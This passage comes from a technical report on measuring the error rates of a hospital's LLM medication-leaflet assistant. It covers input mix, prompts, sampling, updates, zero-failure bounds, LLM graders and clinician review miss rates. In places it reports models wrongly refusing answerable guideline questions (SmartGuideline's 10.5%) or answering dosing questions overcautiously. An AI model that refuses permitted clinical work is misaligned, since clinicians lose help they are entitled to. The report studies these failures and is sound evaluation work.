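Suppose the assistant's error rate is 0.1% for common weekly medicines and 5% for rare ones, and that 1% of the drafts involve a rare one:

g = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

Then the hospital opens a specialist clinic, and the share of rare medicines rises to 10%:

g = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The rate has almost quadrupled, from about 6 wrong drafts a year to about 24, although nobody has changed the model. The manufacturer's test results for each group of medicines are still correct. The occurrence score also stays the same, because both rates are in the top level of Elahi's scale.

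Published tests suggest that differences between inputs can be at least this large. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a generalist physician had asked a specialist for advice. For each case, specialists chose ten variants with changed details that did not affect the right recommendation. In the latest version, tested mostly in May and June 2026, following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

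Results also clustered strongly by case. The intraclass correlation was 0.5 to 0.85, so half or more of the variation came from differences between cases. Eleven versions of one case therefore provide about as much information as one or two separate cases. Wu and colleagues caution that their percentages describe a selected set of cases and are not rates of harm in real care.

An average can hide a group of patients for whom a model behaves quite differently. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (May 2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, asked four models to find missing kidney-protecting drugs in 100 invented patient files. All four found 97% to 100% of the omissions for two drug classes whose criteria were in the prompt. They differed much more on the third class, renin–angiotensin system inhibitors (which lower blood pressure), in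 20 patients with almost no kidney function. Grok 4.1 Fast flagged the missing drug in 85% of these patients, GPT-5.4 in 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 in 10% each.

GPT-5.4's 55% consisted of all 11 patients who were not on dialysis and none of the 9 who were. A dialysis unit would therefore see a very different rate from a general kidney clinic using the same model. The model's answers for the 9 dialysis patients were not necessarily mistakes, because the main guideline doesn't recommend starting the drug in patients on dialysis, and the model gave a defensible reason each time.

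The failure rate also depends on the type of question. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 14 models that chose the right antibiotic 30% to 100% of the time, but whose accuracy on dose and duration was only 0% to 92%. The eight models in the paracetamol and ibuprofen test did worst on questions with missing information, averaging 43.4% accuracy. The assistant will get such questions whenever a doctor leaves the frequency out of a record.

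### Wording, context and retrieved text

Two inputs can describe the same patient and still have different error probabilities. Every model that Wu and colleagues tested did worse on variants of the cases than on the originals, even though the right advice was the same. An irrelevant line about an old knee operation could therefore affect the dosing frequency in the assistant's leaflet. The direction of such effects is hard to guess. One study in Gorenshtein and colleagues' review found that models answered 92% of informal, social-media-style questions correctly, but only 69% of formal questions about guidelines. Testers who type careful questions into the assistant's question box may therefore get a different error rate from nurses who type in a hurry.

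The manufacturer's own instruction is also part of the input. Kousar and colleagues repeated their dosing test with two additions to the prompt. One was a checklist of things to consider, such as earlier doses, elapsed time and missing information. The other was a fact sheet about the products, including their dose limits. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognized |
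|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

The checklist eliminated the most dangerous error, but with it the model scored below the 32.2% overall that a program would get by always answering "yes". The drug facts raised accuracy in all eight models but made six of them worse at recognizing missing information. Editing a prompt can therefore lower the error rate in one row of the FMEA worksheet and raise it in another.

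The drug-fact result also applies to text that the software retrieves. The assistant retrieves the prescription record, so its error rate depends on documents that the manufacturer doesn't control. If the hospital moves the dosing day from the medicine line to a separate notes field, p(x) changes for every patient on a weekly medicine. An incomplete record can be as harmful as a confusing one. In another study from the infectious-disease review, a model looked for bloodstream infections caused by central lines (tubes into large veins). It wrongly flagged 65% of patients without such an infection when it had only part of the chart, and 25% when it had the complete chart.

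However, more text does not always help. For a patient with 20 medicines, the model has to keep 20 dosing frequencies apart. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, added a summarizing step to a stroke treatment system because long case notes can lower performance. They also gave the models a short sequence of diagnostic steps and a fixed list of treatments to choose from. Across the models, the average share of cases with a hallucination fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The underlying models were the same in both conditions, so a supplier's failure rate for a model alone may differ greatly from that of the finished product.

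### Sampling settings and repeated runs

Lowering the temperature makes improbable wrong words rarer, but it makes a wrong word more likely when that word is the most probable one. If the wrong word has a probability of 60% and the right one 40% at a temperature of 1, the wrong word's probability rises to 69% at 0.5 and to 100% at zero. A lower temperature therefore makes a product more like model B. Whether g rises or falls depends on how often the wrong word is the most probable one. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a related risk in diagnosis, where a low temperature may lead a model to favour the most likely conditions and miss rarer ones.

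Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation that remains at temperature zero mainly to changes in server load. The load determines the size of each batch, which can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Order can affect the result because of rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The assistant's answer to a nurse can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

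In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs, all the same for the first 102 tokens, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. Most such differences are harmless changes in wording. The danger is greatest when the model gives "weekly" and "daily" almost equal probability, which is most likely when the record is ambiguous. The same request could then produce a correct draft in a quiet overnight test and a wrong one during a busy morning.

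Clinical tests have found a lot of this variation. In the questionnaire study, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to zero barely improved the GPT model's consistency, and it still changed its answer in 15.5% of cases. Yeh and colleagues ran every file three times at a temperature of zero. Grok 4.1 Fast identified the same missing drug classes all three times in 89% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 82%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 81%, and DeepSeek R1 in 60%.

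*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. Between July and September 2025, investigators asked six chatbots for antibiotic doses for three critically ill patients with kidney failure. Each investigator put the same questions to one chatbot three times, in a new browser session each time. In the most extreme case, the highest daily dose was eleven times the lowest. The average difference between the lowest and highest dose ranged from 50% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, to 469% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-5. Three questions are too few for a general rate. They were also difficult questions on which experts often recommend a range of doses, though an elevenfold difference is far outside any such range.

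Stable averages can hide changes in individual answers. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar overall scores, but any two of them disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications (95.1% to 96.6% agreement). It is also hard to predict where answers will vary. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that answers varied less for real patients with rare diseases than for medical exam questions.

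Most of the infectious-disease studies that Gorenshtein and colleagues reviewed asked each question only once, so their accuracy figures can't show whether a model behaves more like A or like B.

### Updates

Changes after release were a major source of software failures long before language models. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that software failures caused 242 of the 3,140 device recalls the agency analysed from 1992 to 1998. Of those 242, 192 (79%) were due to defects introduced by changes made after the product first went on sale. Those manufacturers knew they had made a change, but the assistant's manufacturer may rent its model from a supplier that can change the model or the servers without asking.

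Outsiders often can't tell which version of a model they are using. Hambrick and colleagues could not determine the versions behind Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence. When Wu and colleagues tested clinical products by hand, the scores were lower than in their automated tests wherever they had both. The two sets of tests took place at different times, so the gap could reflect an update, a difference between the product and the automated interface, or both. One supplier asked Wu and colleagues to repeat a test because it had been updating its system.

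Switching to a model with higher overall accuracy can still make a dangerous error more frequent. In the dosing test, replacing the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with the 32-billion-parameter version would have raised accuracy from 53.0% to 57.8%, but it would also have raised the share of prohibited doses that the model approved from 14.0% to 24.6%. Manufacturers therefore need to keep monitoring for changes after release, even when the supplier describes an update as an improvement.

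### What the rate counts

The CREOLA study showed how much an error rate differs when counted per sentence and per note, and it can differ again when counted per patient. Suppose each patient goes home four times a year with the same prescription record, and 1% of drafts are wrong. Under model A, about 3.9% of patients receive at least one wrong leaflet during the year. Under model B, only 1% do, but all four of their leaflets are wrong. A patient who gets the same wrong instruction every time is less likely to notice a change, so model B can affect fewer patients but put each of them in greater danger.

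Some studies count each case once, however many errors it contains. Yan and colleagues counted hallucinations this way, so their 20.6% of cases isn't comparable with CREOLA's 1.47% of sentences. In other studies the unit is unclear. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June 2025. It reports critical safety issues in 2.3% of responses at the lowest level of complexity and 23.1% at the highest. But three models and six prompting styles give only 18 responses per level, so a single bad response would be 5.6%, more than the 2.3% reported. The percentages must count something else, and a manufacturer can't use them as rates per response. The finding that difficult cases had more problems may still be right.

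The failure rate depends just as much on how the error is defined. GPT-5.6-terra answered 45.2% of the dosing questions incorrectly, but many of the wrong answers were overcautious. It approved only 14.9% of the prohibited doses, and these approvals made up 7.4% of all 230 questions. In the kidney study, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 18.1% of the omissions under the investigators' own rules. When the investigators excluded the 20 patients for whom the guideline makes no recommendation, the miss rate for the same outputs fell to 1.2%.

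Omissions can also make up most of the errors in a total. They accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, so a team that counted only false statements would have reported a far lower rate for the same advice.

### When a rate can be estimated

g is still a definite number if the manufacturer freezes the product, defines the population of inputs and states which error it is counting. Engineers use a motor's failure rate even though it, too, applies only to a certain design under a certain load. A random sample of inputs from the defined population gives an unbiased estimate of g, whether the model behaves like A or B and even if nobody knows any p(x). The precision of that estimate for a rare error is a separate problem.

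Narrow tasks are the most promising. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* tested a model that had to follow one hospital's protocol for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection. In simulated cases, its recommendations followed the protocol closely, and refining the prompt substantially reduced clinically significant errors. Writing leaflets is also a fairly narrow task for the assistant, because the record normally contains the correct frequency. The scope case is much harder to sample because staff can ask anything, and they will probably ask for more treatment advice once they discover that the assistant gives it.

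Each of the three conditions has drawbacks. Freezing the product means fixing the model, the prompt, the settings and the retrieval software. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends running the model locally, locking its weights to one version, and logging the prompts and other parameters. It also reports that suppliers' reproducibility features, such as fixed random seeds and identifiers for the server configuration, did not produce identical outputs. A failure rate can be estimated without identical outputs, but an unannounced change of model would invalidate the estimate. Local hosting prevents such changes, but the manufacturer has to buy and maintain the servers. It also cannot use the supplier's improvements until it has repeated the tests.

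To define the input population, the manufacturer needs a random sample of real records, with permission to use them, from the hospitals where the assistant will work. Invented records are cheaper, but they reflect what the test writers thought of. A hospital with a different mix of patients needs a new estimate. The manufacturer can save some work by measuring the error rate separately for common and rare medicines, then recalculating g for each hospital's mix. But if only 1% of the 4,000 drafts involve a rare medicine, one year yields only 40 examples with the highest error rate.

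A precisely defined error is easier to count, but its rate covers less. Two pharmacists will seldom disagree about whether a draft has "daily" where the record has "weekly", but they may well disagree about whether a leaflet is "unsafe", which is closer to what a patient cares about. With precise definitions, the assistant's hazard table needs a separate rate for each of its ten rows, and the team can't infer anything about omitted allergies from a low rate of wrong frequencies.

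## How far can testing bound the rate of a rare, dangerous error?

Suppose the manufacturer freezes the assistant, randomly selects 300 prescription records that include a weekly medicine, and finds that all 300 drafts state the right frequency. The true output error rate, g, may still be above zero, but the test can set an upper limit on it.

If each draft independently has a probability g of containing the error, the probability that n drafts contain none is (1 − g)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of g at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

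(1 − g)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − g) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

g ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − g) is close to −g when g is small. The result is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. For smaller series, the exact formula is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

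If 300 drafts are tested and none contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or about 40 wrong drafts among the 4,000 the assistant writes each year. The true rate may be far lower. The test shows only that a rate above 1% would probably have produced at least one error.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how many error-free cases a tester needs for several target error rates. The table applies these figures to the assistant and adds a row for a rate of one in a million.

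| Rate to rule out | Error-free drafts needed | Time for the hospital to produce them | Wrong drafts a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4 weeks | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 months | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7.5 years | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 750 years | 0.004 |

A team that has tested fewer than about 3,000 drafts, all free of the error, can't rule out the worst occurrence score on Elahi's scale. It also can't show that the error qualifies for the best score, which requires a rate below one in a million.

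A product that meets its target can also fail such a test. If the target is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 30,000, the chance of finding no errors in 30,000 drafts is only 37%. One error in n drafts raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 47,000 drafts in total to show that the product meets the same target.

A test of 300 records with no errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate if the team got there by correcting the prompt after each failed test and trying again. A product whose error rate stays at 1% passes a single test about 5% of the time, but has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts on fresh records. Retesting on the same 300 records is worse, because the team has already adjusted the prompt to suit them.

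### The SmartGuideline tests

The AI Airlock tests of SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's clinical guideline assistant, are a practical example of a result without errors. UK doctors put randomly assigned questions to either SmartGuideline or unmodified GPT-4o without knowing which system was answering. The questions came from national clinical guidelines and the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines. Reviewers checked every answer by hand, using CREOLA's definition of a "major" hallucination. They counted a failure to answer as an omission if the necessary information was available.

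| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First test: answers | 333 | 80 |
| Major hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 35 (10.5%) | 0 |
| Second test: answers | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Omissions | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The figures for the first test come from the MHRA workshop report. A later account lists 413 answers for SmartGuideline instead of 333, which may be the total for both systems (333 + 80).

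SmartGuideline had 0 hallucinations in 333 responses, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.9% on its hallucination rate. But 35 of those responses were wrongful refusals, which cannot contain a hallucination. Excluding them leaves 298 responses and raises the bound to 1%.

The two systems can be compared despite their unequal sample sizes. If both had the same error rate, the chance that all six major hallucinations would fall among GPT-4o's 80 answers would be about 1 in 22,000, so SmartGuideline almost certainly hallucinated less on these questions. The smaller sample mainly makes GPT-4o's hallucination rate uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%. It also makes GPT-4o's record of no wrongful refusals weak evidence, because 0 in 80 is compatible with a rate of up to 3.7%.

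The planners chose the sample size to detect a difference between no hallucinations and about 5%, and calculated that 203 answers per system would be enough. Detecting a difference of that size is much easier than showing that a rate is very low.

In the second test, 0 in 436 gives an upper bound of 0.7%. Pooling the two tests would lower it to 0.4%, but that figure would describe neither version of the product, because AutoMedica had changed it between the tests, partly by adding information on medicines.

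The project team then scored the results using ISO 14971. Because nobody had observed a hallucination from SmartGuideline, the team gave its hallucinations the lowest score for both likelihood and severity. The test result does not support either score. An upper bound of 0.7% is consistent with three wrong answers in every 500, and severity depends on what an error would do to a patient, regardless of whether one occurred in testing.

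### Why repeated runs add little

AutoMedica also ran 1,000 queries ten times each. The ten answers to each query were very similar in meaning, with scores of 94% and 97% on two automated measures. The wording varied more, even though SmartGuideline always picks the most probable next token.

This test measured consistency, and its metrics would be poorly suited to the dose case. Software that scores overall similarity would rate two leaflets as almost identical if their only difference was "daily" versus "weekly".

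Suppose, however, that reviewers had checked all 10,000 answers and found no errors. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.03% if the answers were independent, but ten answers to the same query are not independent, because a model that gets a query right once will probably get it right again.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors are equally likely on every query, and 1 if each query always goes right or always goes wrong. With k runs per query, the correlation inflates the variance of the estimated rate by a factor called the design effect:

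design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

For k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 1,800 independent ones. Repeating the 1,000 queries more times would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000/ρ, or 2,000.

Measured correlations vary a good deal.

- Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge the same answers ten times each. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.
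- In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, ρ was only 0.171. But each prompt recurred about 25 times, so 8,830 responses to 350 prompts were still worth only about 1,716.
- The runs in *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, barely varied at a temperature of zero. Counting every run would have inflated 225 cases to 6,750.

Putting the effective number into the rule of three gives a bound of about 0.16% for the 10,000 clean answers. Kaur warns that this is a rough approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no errors. Kaur recommends modelling how the error probability varies between prompts. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of 0.10% with the same ρ.

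The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no errors, though, because every result is the same. They would have to borrow a value from another kind of error or another product. The safe choice is ρ = 1, which counts each query once and gives a bound of 0.3%. For the assistant, one run on each of 3,000 different records is therefore much better evidence than ten runs on each of 300.

### What the limit is for very reliable software

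Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, testing one copy would take more than a million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

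Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in normal use. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days.

The assistant partly fits this exception. The hospital takes 7.5 years to produce 30,000 weekly-medicine drafts, but a server could generate them from old records far sooner. The manufacturer would still need the records, probably from several hospitals, and checking the drafts at two minutes each would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

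Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long software that has run without failure is likely to continue doing so. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the probability that it survives a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. If we count drafts instead of hours, an assistant that has produced 300 clean drafts would have a 300/(300 + 4,000), or 7%, chance of getting through the next year's 4,000 drafts without a wrong frequency. It would need 4,000 clean drafts to have an even chance.

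Littlewood and Strigini add that the test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that evidence gathered before a repair does not automatically apply afterwards, because the repair may introduce a new fault. A change to the assistant's prompt counts as a repair in this sense.

The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, although other writers have often credited them with one. They also observe that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt concerns whether the test correctly recognizes failures. This concern is greater for a language model, because its correct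 answers can take many forms.

### Choosing which records to test

A simple random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases. In the earlier example, 1% of the weekly-medicine drafts involved a rare medicine, and these had an error rate of 5%, compared with 0.1% for the common ones. A random sample of 300 drafts would contain about three that involved a rare medicine, and there would be an 86% chance that it contained no errors from this group.

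In stratified sampling, the team divides the records into groups, decides how many to draw from each, and weights each group's error rate by the group's share of real use. With 150 rare and 150 common drafts, it should expect seven or eight errors among the rare ones. Rare drafts make up 1% of real use, so seven errors among them would contribute 1% × 7/150, or 0.047%, to g.

Oversampling the rare medicines weakens the bound for the assistant as a whole. If all 300 drafts are correct, the bound for the rare medicines is 2%, far better than three rare drafts could give. But the overall bound is also almost 2%, twice what a simple random sample of 300 would have given, because only 150 of the drafts represent 99% of the use. Stratified sampling is good for finding errors in a suspect group and setting a separate limit there, but a low overall bound still requires a large sample.

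The team can also select records by the harm that an error would cause, for example by testing more methotrexate records than folic acid records. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) lets testers change the selection during the test, as long as they know the ratio of how often they draw each kind of case to how often it occurs in use. They then divide each error by that ratio. With the equal split above, an error on a rare medicine counts as 0.02 errors and one on a common medicine as 1.98. These weights become wrong if the real shares change, for example because the hospital opens a specialist clinic.

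### Testing the question box

In the scope case, the team has to write the test questions itself. Suppose it writes 300 that invite treatment advice, and the assistant declines every time. The 1% bound then applies only to questions like these. Kaur shows that, without an assumption connecting the test inputs to those in real use, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the error rate in use. The assistant could fail on every question that begins "Which day do we stop…" and still pass if no tester used that wording.

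Questions written from the same template cluster, as repeated runs do. If the 300 questions come from 30 templates with ten variants each, even a low ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9. The questions then give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

The rule of three also applies only to an error that somebody has defined. Li and colleagues address failures that nobody has thought of by bounding the probability that the next output contains a type of failure not yet seen. Good and Turing's classic estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of outputs. If the answers to 1,000 staff questions include 12 types of failure that each occur only once, the next answer has about a 1.2% chance of containing a new type.

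Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid even if testers check it after every output and stop as soon as it is low enough. They tested it on records of real sessions with AI coding assistants, after sorting the failures into 538 types. Getting the bound below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. Hospital questions may be less varied, but the result suggests that a few hundred are unlikely to reveal every way the question box can fail.

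### Using prior information

A manufacturer rarely starts with no knowledge, and Bayesian statistics can combine earlier evidence with the results of a new test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a drug that makes parts of the body easier to see on a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But suppose doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, they could be 95% sure that the risk was below 0.11%.

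The bound is 16 times lower for the same patients. It could rise to 0.4% if the expected risk stayed at 1.5 per 1,000 but the strength of the doctors' belief in it changed. Winkler and colleagues also found that priors meant to express ignorance gave values from almost zero to 1.8%, so the result still depends on which supposedly neutral prior is used.

The natural prior for the assistant is the record of an earlier version. Using it assumes that the new version fails at a similar rate, which is reasonable after a change to the screen layout but doubtful after a change of model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if a short test appears to prove very high reliability, nearly all the confidence must have come from the prior. The team should therefore report the bound with and without the prior, to show how much of the claim depends on the new drafts.

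### Automated graders

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask, before applying the rule of three, how thoroughly the investigators looked for the event. This question is especially important when a language model grades the drafts instead of a pharmacist.

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of wrong drafts that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of correct drafts that it passes. The share of all drafts that it flags, f, is therefore:

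f = s × g + (1 − c) × (1 − g)

Solving for g gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

g = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If a grader misses errors, a bound calculated from its results will be too low. Suppose a grader flags 70% of wrong drafts, never flags a correct one, and passes all 300 drafts in the test. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of drafts that are both wrong and flagged, which equals the grader's sensitivity (s) times the true error rate (g). Dividing by 0.7 gives a bound on g of about 1.4%. At 4,000 drafts a year, the bound is 57 wrong drafts a year instead of 40. With a sensitivity of 50%, it would be 80.

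The team also has to measure the grader's sensitivity, which requires wrong drafts. Real ones are rare, so the team will probably have to plant errors. If the grader catches all of 20 planted errors, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is only 86%. By the rule of three, showing a sensitivity above 99% would require it to catch all of about 300. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A grader built on the same model as the assistant could misread "MTX 10 mg Mon" in the same way and approve the wrong draft.

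*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both the grader's sensitivity and its specificity. In one of the paper's examples, it takes about 200 human-checked cases to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that width may be enough to compare two chatbots, but it is far too wide to bound an error rate of 0.1%.

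At such low error rates, false alarms cause most of the difficulty. Suppose 30 of 30,000 drafts are wrong, and the grader has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. It will flag 21 wrong drafts and about 300 correct ones, 1.07% of the total. If the team estimates the false alarm rate at 1.1% instead of the true 1%, the corrected error rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction for a different task and set negative results to zero, but such a zero is not evidence that the drafts are safe. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a grader barely distinguishes right from wrong, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero.

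A pharmacist can remove the false alarms by checking the 321 flagged drafts instead of all 30,000. The nine missed errors remain among the 29,679 drafts that passed. A pharmacist who checks a random 300 of those has only about a 9% chance of finding at least one error.

Adding graders helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models tended to make the same mistakes, so the panel was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

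Li and colleagues tested a safer combination, in which people check a random share of the outputs and the statistics allow for the automated grader's mistakes. To reach the same 10% bound on unseen failures, this approach needed an average of 896 human labels instead of 3,045, but it needed 8,943 sessions, almost three times as many. It would suit a manufacturer with plenty of records and few pharmacists.

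Ordinary code may grade the dose case better than a language model can. It can check whether the draft gives the same frequency as the record. The team can give it every phrase the assistant is likely to use, such as "once a week" or "every Monday", and have it send any draft it can't interpret to a pharmacist. No comparable check exists for a free-text answer about an anticoagulant.

### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

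Some newer methods use the model's probabilities to estimate the rate of a failure that is too rare to observe directly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a model before and after additional training meant to suppress a failure. The method calculates how the training changed the probability of each token, then reverses and exaggerates that change until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate under these conditions and extrapolates back to the real model.

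In the main example, the failure was code whose running time could leak a secret. Across 41 tests on various failures, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct measurement could take hundreds of thousands. The extrapolation assumes that the trend in the measured range continues down to the rare rates, which the team can't check without the large test it wants to avoid.

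*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. Software monitors the model's internal signals while the model writes, and repeatedly moves computing effort to the unfinished outputs that seem most likely to end in the failure. It then weights the results to correct for this selection.

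The method of Reichherzer and colleagues mainly estimates how often a failure occurs when the model answers the same prompt many times, which is p(x) for one record. The assistant's team could use it to find out how often "MTX 10 mg Mon" becomes "daily", but would still need a representative sample of records to estimate g. Both methods also need access to the model's inner workings, and the first needs two versions of the model. A manufacturer that runs an open model on its own servers can get this access, but one that rents a model through a supplier's interface usually can't.

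## How often does a wrong output get past review and harm a patient?

The clean test of 300 drafts put an upper bound of 1% on the assistant's output error rate, g, which allows up to 40 wrong drafts a year. To estimate how many of those would harm a patient, the team also needs the review miss rate, m, and P2, the probability that a missed error leads to harm.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
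| Drafts with a weekly medicine | 4,000 a year | Counted |
| g | At most 1% | Bound from the test |
| m | 0.2 | Assumed |
| P2 | 0.1 | Assumed |

With these values, 40 × 0.2 = 8 wrong instructions reach patients each year, and 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 patients a year suffer serious harm. The 0.8 is an upper figure only with respect to g. If m were 0.7 instead of 0.2, 2.8 patients a year would suffer serious harm.

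### How many errors do reviewers catch?

The most direct way to measure m is to plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind with AI-drafted messages to patients, in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. It also cites a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught 61.8% on average. Individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so m can depend heavily on who reviews the draft.

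In a small trial of *CARE*, three clinicians checked each AI-written summary against its source document and marked missing important content. Without help from the software, they found 50.4% of the omissions, although they knew what to look for and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. A language model had decided which omissions counted. *For the record*, a review of ambient voice technology, reports a much better result for speech recognition, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

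The table shows what these results would mean for the assistant if g were 1%.

| What people reviewed | Approximate m | Wrong instructions reaching patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition notes | 0.12 | 5 |
| Reports with missing words | 0.38 | 15 |
| Summaries with omissions | 0.50 | 20 |
| Messages to patients with planted errors | 0.67–0.75 | 27–30 |

Comparing one word in a leaflet with one line of a record is easier than judging a whole message, so 0.2 may be realistic for the dose case. But it is near the optimistic end of the published range, so the team shouldn't describe it as cautious.

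The manufacturer could run its own experiment on the wards if somebody intercepts the planted errors before patients see them. It would need to plant many errors to estimate m precisely. If reviewers miss 4 of 20, the estimate is 0.2, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.44, which means between 2 and 17 wrong instructions getting past review each year. The planted errors also have to be rare, because a nurse who finds a mistake in every third draft will read the next one more carefully than a nurse who finds one a year.

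Corrections in normal use don't reveal m, because nobody records the errors they miss. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners (GPs), 41% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of their notes, and 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. The GPs who corrected few notes may have had better software or read less carefully.

An audit of unreviewed notes suggests that careless reading is plausible. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. A doctor who corrected only 10% of such notes would miss at least two thirds of the faulty ones. However, in a sample of the audited notes, the share judged faulty ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard the reviewers applied, so any estimate of m based on the audit would vary too. Planted errors avoid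 this problem because the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong.

### How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

In the scope case, the nurse who asked the question is the only person who can stop a wrong answer. Here m is the share of wrong answers the nurse acts on. The closest evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

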